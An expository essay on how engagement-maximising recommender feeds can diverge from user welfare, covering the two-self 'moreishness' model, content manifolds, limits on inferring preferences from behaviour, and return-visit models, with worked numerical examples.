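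Theory gives some reason to expect moreishness and value to go together. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) models creators who compete for a place in an engagement-ranked feed. They can win clicks with misleading titles, which take little effort, or with better content, which takes more, and users leave if their utility falls below zero. In equilibrium, clickbait and investment in quality are positively correlated, presumably because a creator who relies more on tricks must also offer better content to keep people from leaving. If real creators behave like this, the sensational videos on a platform may also be fairly good ones, and removing them would take away something users value.

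### The content manifold

A real platform cannot set moreishness directly, as the platform in these examples could, and it does not know p, q or v for anything it shows. It controls observable features, such as a video's topic, format and source. Each choice of features produces some combination of value, span and moreishness, which the platform cannot observe. Kleinberg and colleagues use the term "content manifold" for the set of these combinations that a platform can reach with the content available to it.

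You can picture the manifold as a region on a map where each point is a possible feed. The platform moves around the region by changing features, and at each point it can measure only how long sessions last. Whether it reaches a feed that is good for users depends on the region's shape.

Suppose the platform starts from the earlier feed with p = 0, q = 0.8 and v = 3, where sessions last 5 items and utility is 10. On one manifold, the available changes make the content better, raising q to 0.85 and v to 3.05. Sessions lengthen to 6.7 items and utility rises to 13.7. On another manifold, the changes only make the content more moreish. At p = 0.625, sessions also last 6.7 items, but utility falls to 8.3. The platform observes the same average session length in both cases, so it cannot tell from that alone which manifold it is on.

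In the paper's comparison, junk food is a manifold with low nutritional value and high moreishness, while salad is one with high nutritional value and low moreishness. Junk foods vary in how healthy they are, and salads vary in how moreish they are. A cook who always makes whatever people eat most of might therefore produce healthy salads and unhealthy sweets.

A platform can generate a manifold by mixing sources. The paper shows that if the platform draws each item at random from several sources, the feed's value, span and moreishness are the weighted averages of those of its sources. The effects on the user do not average in the same way. In another invented example, a platform has science lectures with p = 0 and prank clips with p = 0.95, both with v = 3 and q = 0.8. A feed of only pranks would keep the user for 24 items and give a utility of −9, so nobody would open it. A half-and-half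 feed has p = 0.475, and the user stays for 5.9 items and gains a utility of 9.1.

Engagement is highest when the mixture is just under 96 per cent pranks, which brings p to 10/11 and the session to 15 items. The rest is lectures, which lower the average moreishness just enough that people are still willing to come. A platform that maximises engagement therefore keeps very little good content, but it can't remove all of it without losing its users.

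### Two ways for engagement and utility to come apart

Manifolds can have all sorts of shapes, but Kleinberg and colleagues prove that only two things can make engagement and utility point to different feeds. Take the feed on a manifold that maximises engagement, and call it the engaging feed. Take the one that maximises utility and call it the beneficial feed. Suppose that the engaging feed gives strictly longer sessions and strictly less utility. Then at least one of these must be true:

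1. The engaging feed is more moreish than the beneficial one.
2. The engaging feed has a longer span and a lower value than the beneficial one.

To prove this, suppose the engaging feed is not more moreish. Then the unwanted part of its sessions is no longer than that of the beneficial feed. Since its sessions are longer overall, the wanted part must be longer, which means the engaging feed has a longer span.

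The unwanted part harms users no more than it would with the beneficial feed, yet they are worse off overall, so they must get less total benefit from the wanted part. Since the wanted part is also longer, each item in it must bring less benefit, which means the engaging feed has the lower value. This is true whenever the engaging feed isn't more moreish, so one of the two conditions must always hold.

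Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate the second, less familiar cause with someone looking for a tutorial. A short, clear video gives the viewer a lot of benefit quickly. Replacing it with a series of confusing videos would make engagement appear to rise, but the viewer would benefit less.

Let the concise tutorial have v = 3 and q = 0.8, and a padded one v = 1.5 and q = 0.9, with p = 0 for both. On average, the concise tutorial takes 5 items and gives a utility of 10, while the padded one takes 10 items and gives a utility of 5. Both deliver 15 units of benefit before the cost of time, but the padded version spreads them over twice as many items.

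The viewer of the padded tutorial keeps watching because each item is worth 1.5 and the time is worth only 1 elsewhere. On reflection they would endorse every decision to continue, so they aren't acting on impulse. Even without impulse, then, longer sessions don't always mean happier users. They do if the value of the items stays the same, but a platform comparing one feed with another can't assume that it does. Tools for self-control wouldn't help, because a viewer who set a time limit would stop before learning what they came for.

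In a poster, Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of calculus tutorials, where the most-viewed one may well be the best. This is compatible with the example of the padded tutorial, because views measure how many people chose a tutorial, while session length measures how long they spent on it. More students might choose the concise tutorial and still spend less time on it.

The theorem gives necessary conditions for a divergence, so a platform can't use it as a test for harm. One feed can be both more moreish than another and better for the user, as happened when v = 3 + p and p was below 0.55. The theorem also doesn't measure how much utility the user loses, which can be anything from a trivial amount to all of it.

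### When engagement is good enough

If the two causes are nearly absent, maximising engagement should do little damage, and a further theorem makes this precise. Suppose that no feed on the manifold has moreishness above α, and that the value of every feed is within β of some typical value v₀. Then the utility of the engaging feed is at least

utility of the beneficial feed − 2β × (session length of the beneficial feed) − α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

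Intuitively, if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, a platform can lengthen sessions substantially only by offering content that people want for longer, which benefits them.

Suppose again that the beneficial feed has p = 0, q = 0.8 and v = 3, giving sessions of 5 items and a utility of 10. Let v₀ = 3, β = 0.1 and α = 0.05. The user can lose at most 2 × 0.1 × 5 = 1 from differences in value and at most 0.05 × 3.1/0.95 ≈ 0.16 from moreishness, so the engaging feed gives them a utility of at least 8.84. A platform in this position would have little reason to spend money on finding a better objective.

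The guarantee weakens quickly as content becomes more moreish. If α is 0.5, it falls to 5.9. If α is 0.9, the term for moreishness alone is 27.9, so the theorem gives no guarantee. The guarantee also depends on how much better the content is than the outside option. With v₀ = 1.2, the beneficial feed gives a utility of only 1, and the same small differences in value could eliminate it. "Roughly equal value" therefore has to mean that the differences are small compared with what the user gains from using the platform.

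Both conditions have to hold for everything on the manifold, so they are much more plausible for a small library than for an open platform. The publisher of a language course could review the entire catalogue and find nothing that people would regret binge-watching. A platform that accepts uploads from anyone will have some extremely moreish material, and a search for whatever keeps people longest is likely to find it. Adding content can raise the maximum moreishness but never lower it. Because a platform can't observe p and v, it may also wrongly believe that it is in the safe case.

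### Feeds that react during the session

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the items are independent draws from the same distribution and that the feed does not change in response to the user. They recognise that items at the top of a ranking may differ from those further down. But they argue that even a session too long for the user's good uses up only a tiny part of the available content, so the later items need not differ much from the earlier ones.

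This deals reasonably well with the worry about ranking, but not with a feed that adapts during use. If someone lingers on a clip about a celebrity's divorce, the next few items are likely to include more of the same. Suppose system 2 has had enough and p is 0.5. With constant moreishness, the user consumes one unwanted item on average. If the feed adapts, so that the chance of continuing rises to 0.7 after one unwanted item and to 0.9 after two, then stays there, the average is 4 items. In the earlier example, this would reduce utility from 9 to 6. The formulas would still give the correct direction of moreishness's effect but would underestimate its size.

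A session may also change what the user feels like watching, whatever the feed does. *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026) fits a theory of addiction to session records, including more than a million interactions by 10,000 volunteers on a short-video platform. On a service that mixed text and video, it reports slight addictive behaviour towards text in the first 30 seconds and a period of two to three minutes for video. The measure relies on estimated preferences, so it is weak evidence about what users felt. But if the pull of a video depends on when in the session it appears, a single value of p is only an average.

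The user in the basic model also takes whatever comes next. In the model by Anwar and colleagues, which has similar inner selves, users choose from a set of recommendations, and adding a tempting item of little benefit can stop them from choosing a better one. The conflict between the selves can therefore harm users even if they consume only one item and leave. So the problem doesn't depend on the endless feed, though the formulas for session length do.

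### Users who misjudge themselves

The user needs an accurate idea of how much a typical visit will benefit them, but does not need to know p, q or v. Allcott and colleagues found that people underestimated their future use by about 4 per cent on average. An error of this size changes the results very little. In the example with 15 units of benefit, a user who expects 4 per cent less use than occurs will keep visiting unless sessions exceed about 15.6 items. The platform that maximises engagement then leaves them with a utility of about −0.6, rather than the zero they would have had with perfect foresight.

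An average can hide people who misjudge themselves badly. Someone who believes p is 0.9 when it is really 0.95 expects to gain 1 unit from a visit but actually loses 9. In the basic model this user would stay away, but with mistaken beliefs they might keep returning until they learned from experience.

The assumption that system 2 decides whether to open the app is harder to accept. Allcott and colleagues report that more than 70 per cent of the participants in the experiment said they often or always checked their phone immediately on waking. Few of them can have weighed the expected benefit first. If users open the app out of impulse or habit, system 2 cannot refuse a bad visit, and the sudden exit at zero utility may never happen.

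This matters because the model's users can refuse to use the platform. However badly the platform behaves, their expected utility never falls below zero, because they would leave first. The evidence on well-being does not fit this very well. Allcott and colleagues report that deactivating Facebook for four weeks raised an index of subjective well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. In their own experiment, 19 per cent of participants felt that their smartphone use made their lives worse, yet they had evidently kept their phones.

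The conflict isn't decisive, because some people may need a phone for work, and feeling slightly better is not the same as being better off by the standard of the long-run self. But inferring from the model that anyone who keeps coming back must be gaining something would be a mistake. That inference applies the revealed-preference assumption to visits, although the model does not make that assumption for individual items.

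### Habits and the world outside the app

Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish moreishness from addiction, since the user in their model starts each session unaffected by the last. They leave habit formation to future work, and cite the experiment by Allcott and colleagues as evidence that it may play a major role.

That experiment also showed that people can foresee a habit without acting on the knowledge. When participants learned that they would later be paid to use social media less, they correctly predicted that their use would stay lower after the payments ended. Someone who took full account of this would have begun cutting down before the payments started. Participants' advance reduction was only 12 per cent of what the researchers' model implied for such a person, and may have been zero. If system 2 knows about its habits but mostly ignores them, it is less far-sighted than the two-self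 model assumes.

Habit would make moreishness more harmful to users. It would also make short experiments less informative, because a company that compared two feeds for two weeks would miss any effects that built up over the following months.

The formula measures the platform's value relative to the user's outside option, so measured utility also rises when the platform makes that option worse. Suppose that after a year of long evenings on the app, a man has stopped seeing his friends, and W has fallen from 1 to 0.8. Sessions of 15 items used to give him a utility of zero. Now they give him 15 − 0.8 × 15 = 3, although the feed hasn't improved and the rest of his life has got worse. He will also put up with sessions of up to 18.75 items before quitting. Kleinberg and colleagues avoid this problem by holding W fixed, which is reasonable for a single session but less so for a year.

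### What profit would change

The formulas describe the user, so they hold whatever the platform's goal. A greedy platform whose revenue rises in proportion to the time people spend on it will choose the same feed as an altruistic one that treats engagement as a measure of welfare.

Competition changes the analysis, because the alternative to spending an evening on one app is often spending it on another. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) gives the example of Instagram and a rival that both recommend interesting content that isn't addictive. The rival then switches to extremely addictive content, which makes its sessions longer but repels people, so they start fewer. The paper proves that Instagram may then have an incentive to compete for engagement by showing fewer ads, even though its rival has become less attractive. It may even give up so much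 profit that people use it more than before.

This is a theoretical possibility, and nobody has shown that it has happened. The two-self model can't represent it, because in that model the platform has no rival and creators don't respond to what the platform promotes. A manifold can change while a platform is exploring it. If creators learn that the platform rewards long sessions, they will make more of whatever makes sessions longer.

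### Satiation in place of a random end

In the basic model, system 2 stays fully interested in content until it has had enough, but people more often lose interest gradually. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore work out an alternative in which each item's benefit is a fixed fraction γ of the previous item's, so the item in position t, counting from zero, brings a benefit of vγᵗ.

System 2 now chooses to continue up to some position t*, then leaves as soon as system 1 allows it. If the user visits at all, the expected session length is t* + 1/(1 − p). As content becomes more moreish, t* can only stay the same or fall, because a far-sighted user who knows they may have trouble leaving later will take an earlier chance to go.

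With v = 3, W = 1 and γ = 0.8, the paper's formulas imply that at p = 0 the user consumes 5 items, worth 3, 2.4, 1.92, 1.54 and 1.23, and leaves before the sixth, which would be worth less than the outside option. Utility is about 5.1. As p rises to 0.53, sessions lengthen to 6.1 items. The user then becomes warier, with t* falling from 4 to 3, and sessions shorten to 5.1 items. They lengthen again to 6.7 items at p = 0.73, then shorten to 5.7, and the pattern continues until p reaches 10/11, where a session lasts 11 items. Above that level of moreishness, which is the same threshold as in the basic model, the user quits.

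Utility falls smoothly throughout. It is about 4.3 at p = 0.73, 2 at p = 0.875 and zero at p = 10/11. So the central result still holds, since moreishness can raise engagement while lowering utility, and in this example the longest sessions give the user zero utility. The user still quits suddenly, but engagement no longer rises steadily beforehand. A platform that tested small increases in moreishness would find that some of them shortened sessions, and cautious engineers might stop at one of these drops, well before driving the user away.

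The padded tutorial also has a counterpart in this version. With p = 0, content that starts at v = 1.5 and fades slowly (γ = 0.95) keeps the user for 8 items and gives a utility of 2.1, while the content that starts at 3 and fades quickly keeps the user for 5 items and gives a utility of 5.1. So both causes of divergence can still occur. But Kleinberg and colleagues prove their two theorems only for the basic model, so they have not shown that these are the only possible causes when interest fades gradually, or that the same bound on the user's loss holds.

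## Why behaviour alone cannot show what users value

In the earlier example of two manifolds, better content and more moreish content both lengthened the average session to 6.7 items. An analyst could still have told the two feeds apart by checking how many sessions ended after a single item, which would be 15 per cent with the better content and 7.5 per cent with the more moreish content. Kleinberg and colleagues make the stronger claim that a platform can't separate the two causes of longer sessions purely from what users do within them. A short calculation from their formulas shows how even an analyst who looks beyond the average can fail to tell them apart.

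### Two feeds with identical sessions

The wanted part of a session has at least one item, and after each item it continues with probability q. The unwanted part continues with probability p, but it may be empty. If we add one item to the unwanted part, it takes the same form as the wanted part, with p in place of q. So:

session length = (wait governed by q) + (wait governed by p) − 1

The order of addition makes no difference, so swapping p and q does not change the probability of any session length. When p and q differ, the probability of a session of exactly n items is (1 − p)(1 − q)(qⁿ − pⁿ)/(q − p), and swapping them gives the same value.

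Suppose W = 1 and v = 6, and compare two feeds:

| | Feed A | Feed B |
|---|---|---|
| Moreishness (p) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Span (q) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Wanted items | 10 | 2 |
| Unwanted items | 1 | 9 |
| Average session length | 11 | 11 |
| Sessions of one item | 5% | 5% |
| Sessions of more than 20 items | 13.7% | 13.7% |
| Utility | 49 | 1 |

An A/B experiment would not show which changes help users. Suppose the platform starts with p and q both at 0.5, where sessions last 3 items and utility is 9. One team raises the span to 0.9, and another raises the moreishness to 0.9. Both teams see sessions lengthen to 11 items, with the same spread of short and long ones, but raising the span increases utility to 49 while raising the moreishness cuts it to 1. Running the tests on more users would only measure the same rise in session length more precisely.

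The platform can also learn very little about value from session length, because value affects session length only by determining whether the user visits at all. Even if the platform knew that it had Feed A, it could not tell whether v was 6, for a utility of 49, or 2, for a utility of 9.

The exact symmetry depends on how interest ends. In the version of the model where interest fades gradually, every session lasts at least t* + 1 items, and moreishness determines how far longer sessions run past that minimum. An analyst who knew that interest faded gradually could work out both t* and p from the records. But if t* varies between users or from day to day, the pooled records can look just like those of the basic model, and the analyst would need information from outside the records.

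### Any behaviour fits any goal

That analyst at least knows that the user has an impulsive self and a forward-looking one. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could infer without any such knowledge. They describe a person by a reward function, which scores every action in every situation, and a "planner", which turns those scores into behaviour and contains all the person's skill and all their errors. The observer sees only the resulting policy, meaning what the person does in each situation:

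planner(reward function) = policy

Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can produce that policy whatever the reward function is.

The woman who watched her detective series until two in the morning may want nothing at all and simply behave this way. She may want exactly what she does, which is the pure form of the revealed-preference assumption. Or she may want the opposite of everything she does and fail every time to get it. All three explanations predict the same behaviour, on that evening and on every other.

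More observation can't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even when the observer has perfect knowledge of the environment and of the person's policy. Whatever the observer then does on the person's behalf, some reward function that fits the evidence makes the loss at least half as large as the worst possible loss.

The obvious reply is that these explanations are absurd and that a sensible observer would prefer a simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the planner and the reward function. They argue that this preference does not pick out the right explanation:

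1. Any explanation that fits the behaviour also contains it, since running the planner on the reward function produces it. So no explanation can be much simpler than a description of the behaviour.
2. The absurd explanations need only that description and a few lines of code, so they are close to the simplest available.
3. Reversing the sign of the reward function and making the planner pursue the reverse of whatever it is given leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program. A person's real goal and its exact opposite are therefore about equally simple.
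4. A believable account of a person is probably much more complex. It has to specify how strong each bias is, such as why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

The first three steps assume a "reasonable" programming language, one that can express a few basic operations briefly. No agreed definition of "reasonable" excludes a language invented so that the true explanation is a single character. The fourth step is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out that people's judgements of what is rational vary between cultures and even within one person. If the conjecture is right, a believable account must include information that is not in the behaviour.

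A platform has little reason to worry that its users want the opposite of everything they do, because the theorem rules out only inference without assumptions, and nobody infers preferences that way. People often agree when they judge one another's mistakes, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. They hope that a few such "normative assumptions" about goals and errors would let an observer infer the rest from data. Earlier researchers had inferred people's preferences together with particular biases, such as short-sighted planning. Under the modest assumption of the two-self model, session lengths leave open only which number is p and which is q, and how large v is.

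Inferring what users value from their choices usually requires an assumption about how large their errors are. Suppose a man chooses between another episode and bed on 100 evenings, and picks the episode on 90 of them. Many methods assume "noisy rationality", under which people choose better options more often but not always. In the standard version, odds of 9 to 1 mean the episode is worth ln 9 ≈ 2.2 units more than bed. But impulse may add a fixed amount to the episode's appeal at the moment of choice. If it adds 1 unit, the episode is still better on reflection, by 1.2 units, but if it adds 3, bed is better by 0.8. Observing another thousand evenings would make the estimate of 2.2 more precise, but wouldn't show how much to subtract for impulse.

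### Users who choose well

Correcting for impulse would not be enough, because engagement can mislead a platform even when its users have perfect self-control. The padded tutorial was one example. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) gives another, in which the platform neglects unusual tastes.

In their model, a platform offers two items on each visit, and the user takes whichever option is best, including the option of leaving. Popular items have the same average value for everybody. Niche items are worth a great deal to a small share s of users and slightly less than nothing to the rest:

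- For fans, a niche item is worth (1 − s)/s.
- For everyone else, it is worth −1.

If 1 per cent of users are fans, a niche item is worth 99 to each fan, and its average value across all users is zero. The appeal of every option also varies randomly from visit to visit. In this model, engagement is how often the user takes anything, with later visits counting for less.

Besbes and his co-authors prove that if fans of niche items are rare enough, a platform maximises engagement by showing everyone popular items for ever. When popular items are worth 1, a user offered two of them takes one on 84.5 per cent of visits. Replacing one with a niche item lowers most users' rate to 75.5 per cent, and can raise a fan's rate by at most 15.5 percentage points, since nobody can consume on more than 100 per cent of visits. An item worth 99 to the user and an item worth 1 each count as one item consumed,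 so the platform's objective leaves out most of what the fan would gain.

A proposed policy called PEAR begins by offering each user one popular and one niche item. After every visit it updates the probability that the user is a fan of niche items. It keeps offering the mixture until that probability falls below a threshold s, then offers only popular items. When fans are extremely rare, a platform that cared only about the current visit would lose 10.6 per cent of its engagement by using PEAR, while users would gain 29.3 per cent more utility. If the platform valued each visit at 99 per cent of the one before, it would lose only 0.12 per cent of its engagement and users would gain 53.4 per cent. A platform that values future visits loses so little because PEAR soon stops showing niche items to most of the people who dislike them.

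The size of the gain depends on an extreme assumption, because nearly all of it goes to a tiny group of fans who each benefit enormously. Averaged over all users, the fans' benefit is s × (1 − s)/s = 1 − s, which is almost 1 unit per visit however few fans there are. Popular items alone provide about 1.86 units per visit, so serving the fans adds roughly 54 per cent. Besbes and colleagues also simulated a less artificial range of niche tastes, with a platform that did not know the values in advance. The platform showed each user a mix of popular and niche items for a fixed period, then only one type, depending on the user's choices. In many of these simulations, showing only popular items increased engagement very slightly but greatly reduced utility.

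PEAR can improve utility without measuring it because it assumes that users choose what they value. Under that assumption, someone who repeatedly picks niche items over popular ones is probably a fan. But if the niche items are prank clips that appeal to system 1, PEAR will treat a user who can't resist them as a fan and keep supplying them. It is therefore a good remedy for a service whose users choose carefully, but could do harm on one where they don't.

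### The inversion problem

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2023) names the difficulty that all these cases share. In an inversion problem, the goal depends on a mental state that the data do not measure, so somebody has to infer that state from behaviour.

Inferring what users value from their clicks is like using sonar to find how far away an object is. A submarine's crew can measure how long an echo takes to return, but they need physics to convert that time into a distance. If sound travels through the water at 1,500 metres a second, an echo that returns after two seconds comes from an object 1,500 metres away. The speed depends on the water's temperature, pressure and salinity, so a crew with the wrong figures would get the wrong distance however many echoes they timed. A platform likewise needs a theory of how clicks relate to what users value,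 but this is easier to overlook because a click looks so much like a sign of liking.

Engineers usually test an algorithm by checking its predictions against behaviour they kept out of its training data. This makes the mistake harder to notice, because an algorithm that perfectly predicts which videos users will watch passes the test even if users regret watching them.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan imagine a "smart pantry" that restocks itself according to what its owner eats, which can lead to the same mistake the party host made with the crisps. The owner can't resist Doritos, so keeps only a few small bags in the house. The pantry gradually replaces them with large ones. The record of what the owner ate was a poor guide because it reflected both the owner's appetite and the limited supply that restrained it, and the pantry removed that limit.

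Adding more kinds of behaviour to the objective does not alone solve the problem. X's feed combines fifteen predicted actions, but balancing several goals works only if the data measure those goals. Someone still has to decide what a reply or a click shows about the user's welfare.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan suggest that inversion problems, which require inferring mental states from behaviour, may be much more common than problems of pure prediction. They say they struggled to find behaviour that transparently reflects a mental state. They may be right, but many of these problems are mild. For example, an automated pantry can keep milk in stock without any theory of why people drink it.

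### Hurried and deliberate choices

If behaviour is a worse guide to what people value when they act without thinking, an algorithm that learns from hurried choices should reflect their values less accurately than one that learns from deliberate choices. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested this prediction using people's tendency to favour their own group. Psychologists have found that snap decisions are typically more prejudiced than slow ones, and may not match what people would want after thinking about it.

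Participants in two online experiments each chose four films from a set of 42, with a link to watch one of them as a reward. Each film came with a recommendation from a stranger. The experimenters randomly assigned each stranger a name that suggested a particular race and gender. They told some participants that they had five minutes, which was not much time, and showed them a clock counting down in milliseconds. They told the others that they had 15 minutes, which was plenty.

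The first experiment had 981 participants, and the second had 753, all white men. The researchers then trained one ranking algorithm on the rushed choices and another on the deliberate ones, and tested both on the same users, whose choices they had kept out of the training data.

| Favouritism towards own group | Rushed | Deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: people's choices | 3.1 percentage points | 1.4 percentage points |
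| Experiment 1: algorithm's ranking | 2.7 places | about 1 place |
| Experiment 2: people's choices | 0.5 percentage points | 0.8 percentage points |
| Experiment 2: algorithm's ranking | 3.3 places | 1.9 places |

The results of the first experiment fit the prediction. In the second, neither measure of people's choices showed a statistically significant bias towards their own group, yet both algorithms ranked recommendations from that group significantly higher. An algorithm can make a faint bias visible because it averages choices across similar people and films, which removes much of the random variation. It then sorts films by the result, so a small difference in predicted clicks can move a film several places.

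The experiments provide stronger evidence that algorithms can amplify bias than that hurry causes it. In the second experiment, hurried people showed no more favouritism than the others. The significance levels given for the rankings also come from testing whether each gap differs from zero, not whether the rushed gap is larger than the deliberate one.

Agan and colleagues looked for the same pattern on Facebook. They compared News Feed, where people scroll quickly through friends' posts, with People You May Know, which suggests new friends. A survey of 300 users confirmed that people deliberate more over friend suggestions. In the American part of the study, 662 users shared their screens and rated how much they wanted to see each post near the top of their feed.

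News Feed tended to rank the posts people wanted more highly, but it also favoured posts by friends of the user's own race. It ranked these friends' posts from the bottom quarter of users' ratings nearly as high as other friends' posts from the next quarter up. The researchers found no detectable bias in the friend suggestions. They found the same contrast between News Feed and friend suggestions in India, where they defined the groups as Hindus and Muslims.

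The two Facebook systems differ in many ways besides how much thought their users give them, and the researchers describe this evidence as only suggestive. Users might also have overstated their wish to see posts from friends of other races, which would make a fair ranking look biased. The researchers reply that such a tendency should have affected the friend suggestions too. This is not fully convincing, because for friend suggestions the researchers asked how familiar the person was, which users have less reason to misstate. But participants did not know that the study concerned race, and when the researchers asked 50 of them about its purpose, none guessed it.

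### What can break the tie

A platform can compare actions that take different amounts of thought. Clicking is often automatic, while reading an article to the end is usually more deliberate. If a type of content gets many clicks but few people finish it, the platform has reason to suspect that impulse explains part of its appeal. Giving more weight to deliberate actions should reduce the error in estimating what users value, although these actions may be biased too.

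Nobody has observed what people would do with unlimited time to think, so estimating it requires a guess. In the first film experiment, the own-group advantage was 2.7 places with five minutes to choose and about 1 place with 15. If the advantage falls in a straight line, it will reverse to −0.7 places at 25 minutes. If it falls by the same proportion every ten minutes, about 0.4 places will remain. Both curves fit the two observations, so choosing between them requires a theory of how deliberation works. Kleinberg and Mullainathan complain that psychologists usually predict the direction of such effects but not their size. Behavioural economists have had more success with impatience, because they have formal models of it with parameters they can estimate.

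Another approach is to get better evidence from a few people and apply it to many. If a survey showed that 50-year-old pantry owners regretted eating more than a handful of Doritos a week while 18-year-old athletes did not mind, the pantry could apply those results to other owners of similar ages. Not everyone would have to answer the survey, but the relationship between age and regret would have to remain stable.

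A platform can also make progress without inferring a user's whole mental state. People click on results near the top of a search page even when better ones are further down. Researchers measured this tendency with eye tracking, and search engineers used the finding to improve rankings without a complete theory of what searchers want. Similarly, a rough upper limit on value would be enough to distinguish the two feeds with identical sessions. If the platform knew that v was below 5.5, it could rule out Feed B, because a forward-looking user would expect a loss and never open it.

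The platform can also use two other kinds of evidence. One is an anchor, a signal whose relation to value the platform assumes it knows. The other is return visits, which depend more on system 2. For example, if the user's outside option improved from 1 to 1.1, Feed A would still be worth 47.9 and the user would keep returning to it, but Feed B would be worth −0.1 and the user would stop.

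## Return visits and quitting as evidence of welfare

People watching a feed may go on to the next video on impulse, since it is already lined up. When they decide the next day whether to open the app, they have more time to remember how the last visit went. If impulse mainly determines how long people stay and reflection mainly determines whether they come back, return visits should be a better indicator of users' welfare than session length. The platform already records every visit, so it would need no new data.

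The first part of this argument is only partly true, because the viewer of the padded tutorial stayed a long time by repeatedly and deliberately choosing to keep watching. But the argument still holds, since it only requires impulse to distort return visits less than it distorts session length.

Return visits are not always deliberate. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies suggesting that people also return to platforms on impulse, and gives picking up a phone to check for notifications as an example of an impulsive, or system 1, response. A platform could produce more such visits just by sending more notifications. Someone who comes back after a week away has probably thought about it more than someone opening the app for the tenth time that day, so the timing of a return matters too.

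For return visits to be evidence of welfare, people also need a rough idea of what their visits do for them. A regular user has hundreds of past visits to judge by, but if the feed gets worse on Monday, a return on Tuesday mostly reflects the user's memory of the old feed. A short experiment may end before the user learns that the feed has become worse.

### Session length, participation and volume

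The formulas of Kleinberg and colleagues make it possible to compare return visits with session length as objectives. Suppose that users differ only in their outside option, W, which is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. Let q = 0.5, so that everyone wants two items on average, and let value rise with moreishness, so that v = 1 + 0.7p. A user visits as long as the benefit of the wanted items covers the cost of the whole session:

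v/(1 − q) ≥ W × session length

At p = 0.5, for example, the wanted items bring 2 × 1.35 = 2.7 units and the session lasts 3 items, so the 80 per cent of users with W up to 0.9 visit. The last two columns of the table average over all potential users, counting those who stay away as zero.

| Moreishness (p) | Session length | Share who visit | Items consumed per potential user | Utility per potential user |
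|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 100% | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.27 | 2.4 | 100% | 2.37 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | 2.7 | 92% | 2.45 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 80% | 2.40 | 0.48 |
| 0.7 | 4.3 | 38% | 1.63 | 0.15 |

Session length is the worst guide to welfare. A platform that maximised the average length of the sessions it observed would raise p to about 0.81, where sessions average 6.3 items and the last remaining user is about to leave.

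Total volume, the number of items consumed by everyone together, does much better because it falls when people stop coming. It peaks at p ≈ 0.4, where average utility is only 6 per cent below its maximum.

Participation, the share of users who visit, stays at 100 per cent until p reaches 0.29 and then falls. The fall is a clear sign of the harm beyond that point, but participation is the same at p = 0 and p = 0.27, even though users are a fifth better off at p = 0.27.

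Volume and participation are both good guides to welfare here because some users are always close to leaving. If instead everyone has poorer alternatives, with W between 0.2 and 0.6, and v stays at 1 whatever the moreishness, all users keep visiting until p reaches 0.57. By then sessions have lengthened from 2 items to 3.3 and average utility has fallen from 1.2 to 0.67, yet participation is unchanged and volume has risen by two-thirds. A platform whose users have poor alternatives can therefore make them much worse off before any of them quits.

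If a platform dropped niche items but their fans kept visiting, participation, like engagement, would not reflect most of the fans' loss.

### How "System-2 Recommenders" separates two kinds of return

Agarwal and colleagues, who worked at Meta's AI research laboratory, object that the two-self model treats visiting as all or nothing. In their model, a user's rate of visiting rises and falls with their experience of past sessions. Impulse and utility both bring people back, and the researchers try to tell the two apart by how long their effects last.

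The model uses a Hawkes process, a random sequence of events in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely. Earthquakes are a standard example, since one earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks for a while. Here the events are visits. If s is the time since a past visit, then a user's current rate of visiting is

μ + Σ [α₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂s)]

where the sum runs over all the user's past visits. The base rate μ covers visits that no earlier visit caused. Each past visit adds an impulsive part, with subscript 1, and a utility part, with subscript 2. The α for each part is the number of further visits it directly causes on average, and the β is how fast its effect fades. Agarwal and colleagues assume that β₁ is larger than β₂, because people should soon get bored with content that is merely moreish, while useful content should keep bringing them back.

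The two α values depend on what the user saw. The model describes each item by a list of numbers and averages these lists over the session. It gives each user two hidden lists of the same length, one for what they find moreish and one for what benefits them. The better a session matches each list, the higher the corresponding α. The model caps both values at 0.5 because visits would multiply without limit if each one caused more than one further visit on average.

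The paper's simulations use μ = 0.3, β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1, without specifying a unit of time. Suppose the unit is days, and that a session of prank clips has α₁ = 0.4 and α₂ = 0.1, while a session of science lectures has α₁ = 0.1 and α₂ = 0.4.

| | After pranks | After lectures |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of visiting immediately afterwards | 2.0 a day | 1.1 a day |
| Rate one day later | 0.37 a day | 0.45 a day |
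| Further visits directly caused, in total | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Of these, visits after the first day | 0.04 | 0.15 |

The prank session and the lecture session cause the same number of return visits, so a platform that only counted returns would rate them equally. The pranks bring people back sooner, but after about 11 hours the lectures have the stronger effect. A platform that ignored returns within the first day would count more than three times as many caused by the lectures as by the pranks.

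Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, only one set of values for μ, the βs and the two hidden lists fits a given pattern of visits. With enough data, the standard method finds these values by choosing the ones that make the observed visits most probable. The proof works because a curve made by adding a fast decay to a slow one can't also be made from decays with another pair of speeds. The curve's shape therefore determines the two speeds, and the way its height varies with the content determines the user's two lists.

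This avoids the problem with session lengths, where swapping p and q leaves the data unchanged. But the mathematics recovers only a fast effect and a slow effect. All of the method's conclusions about welfare depend on the assumption that the slow effect is utility.

The proof has other conditions that a real platform might struggle to meet:

- The platform must already have an accurate description of every item.
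- What it shows must not depend on when the user visited before, though most feeds learn from a user's history.
- The user must see enough variety to reveal their taste for every kind of content, presumably including some that does them no good.

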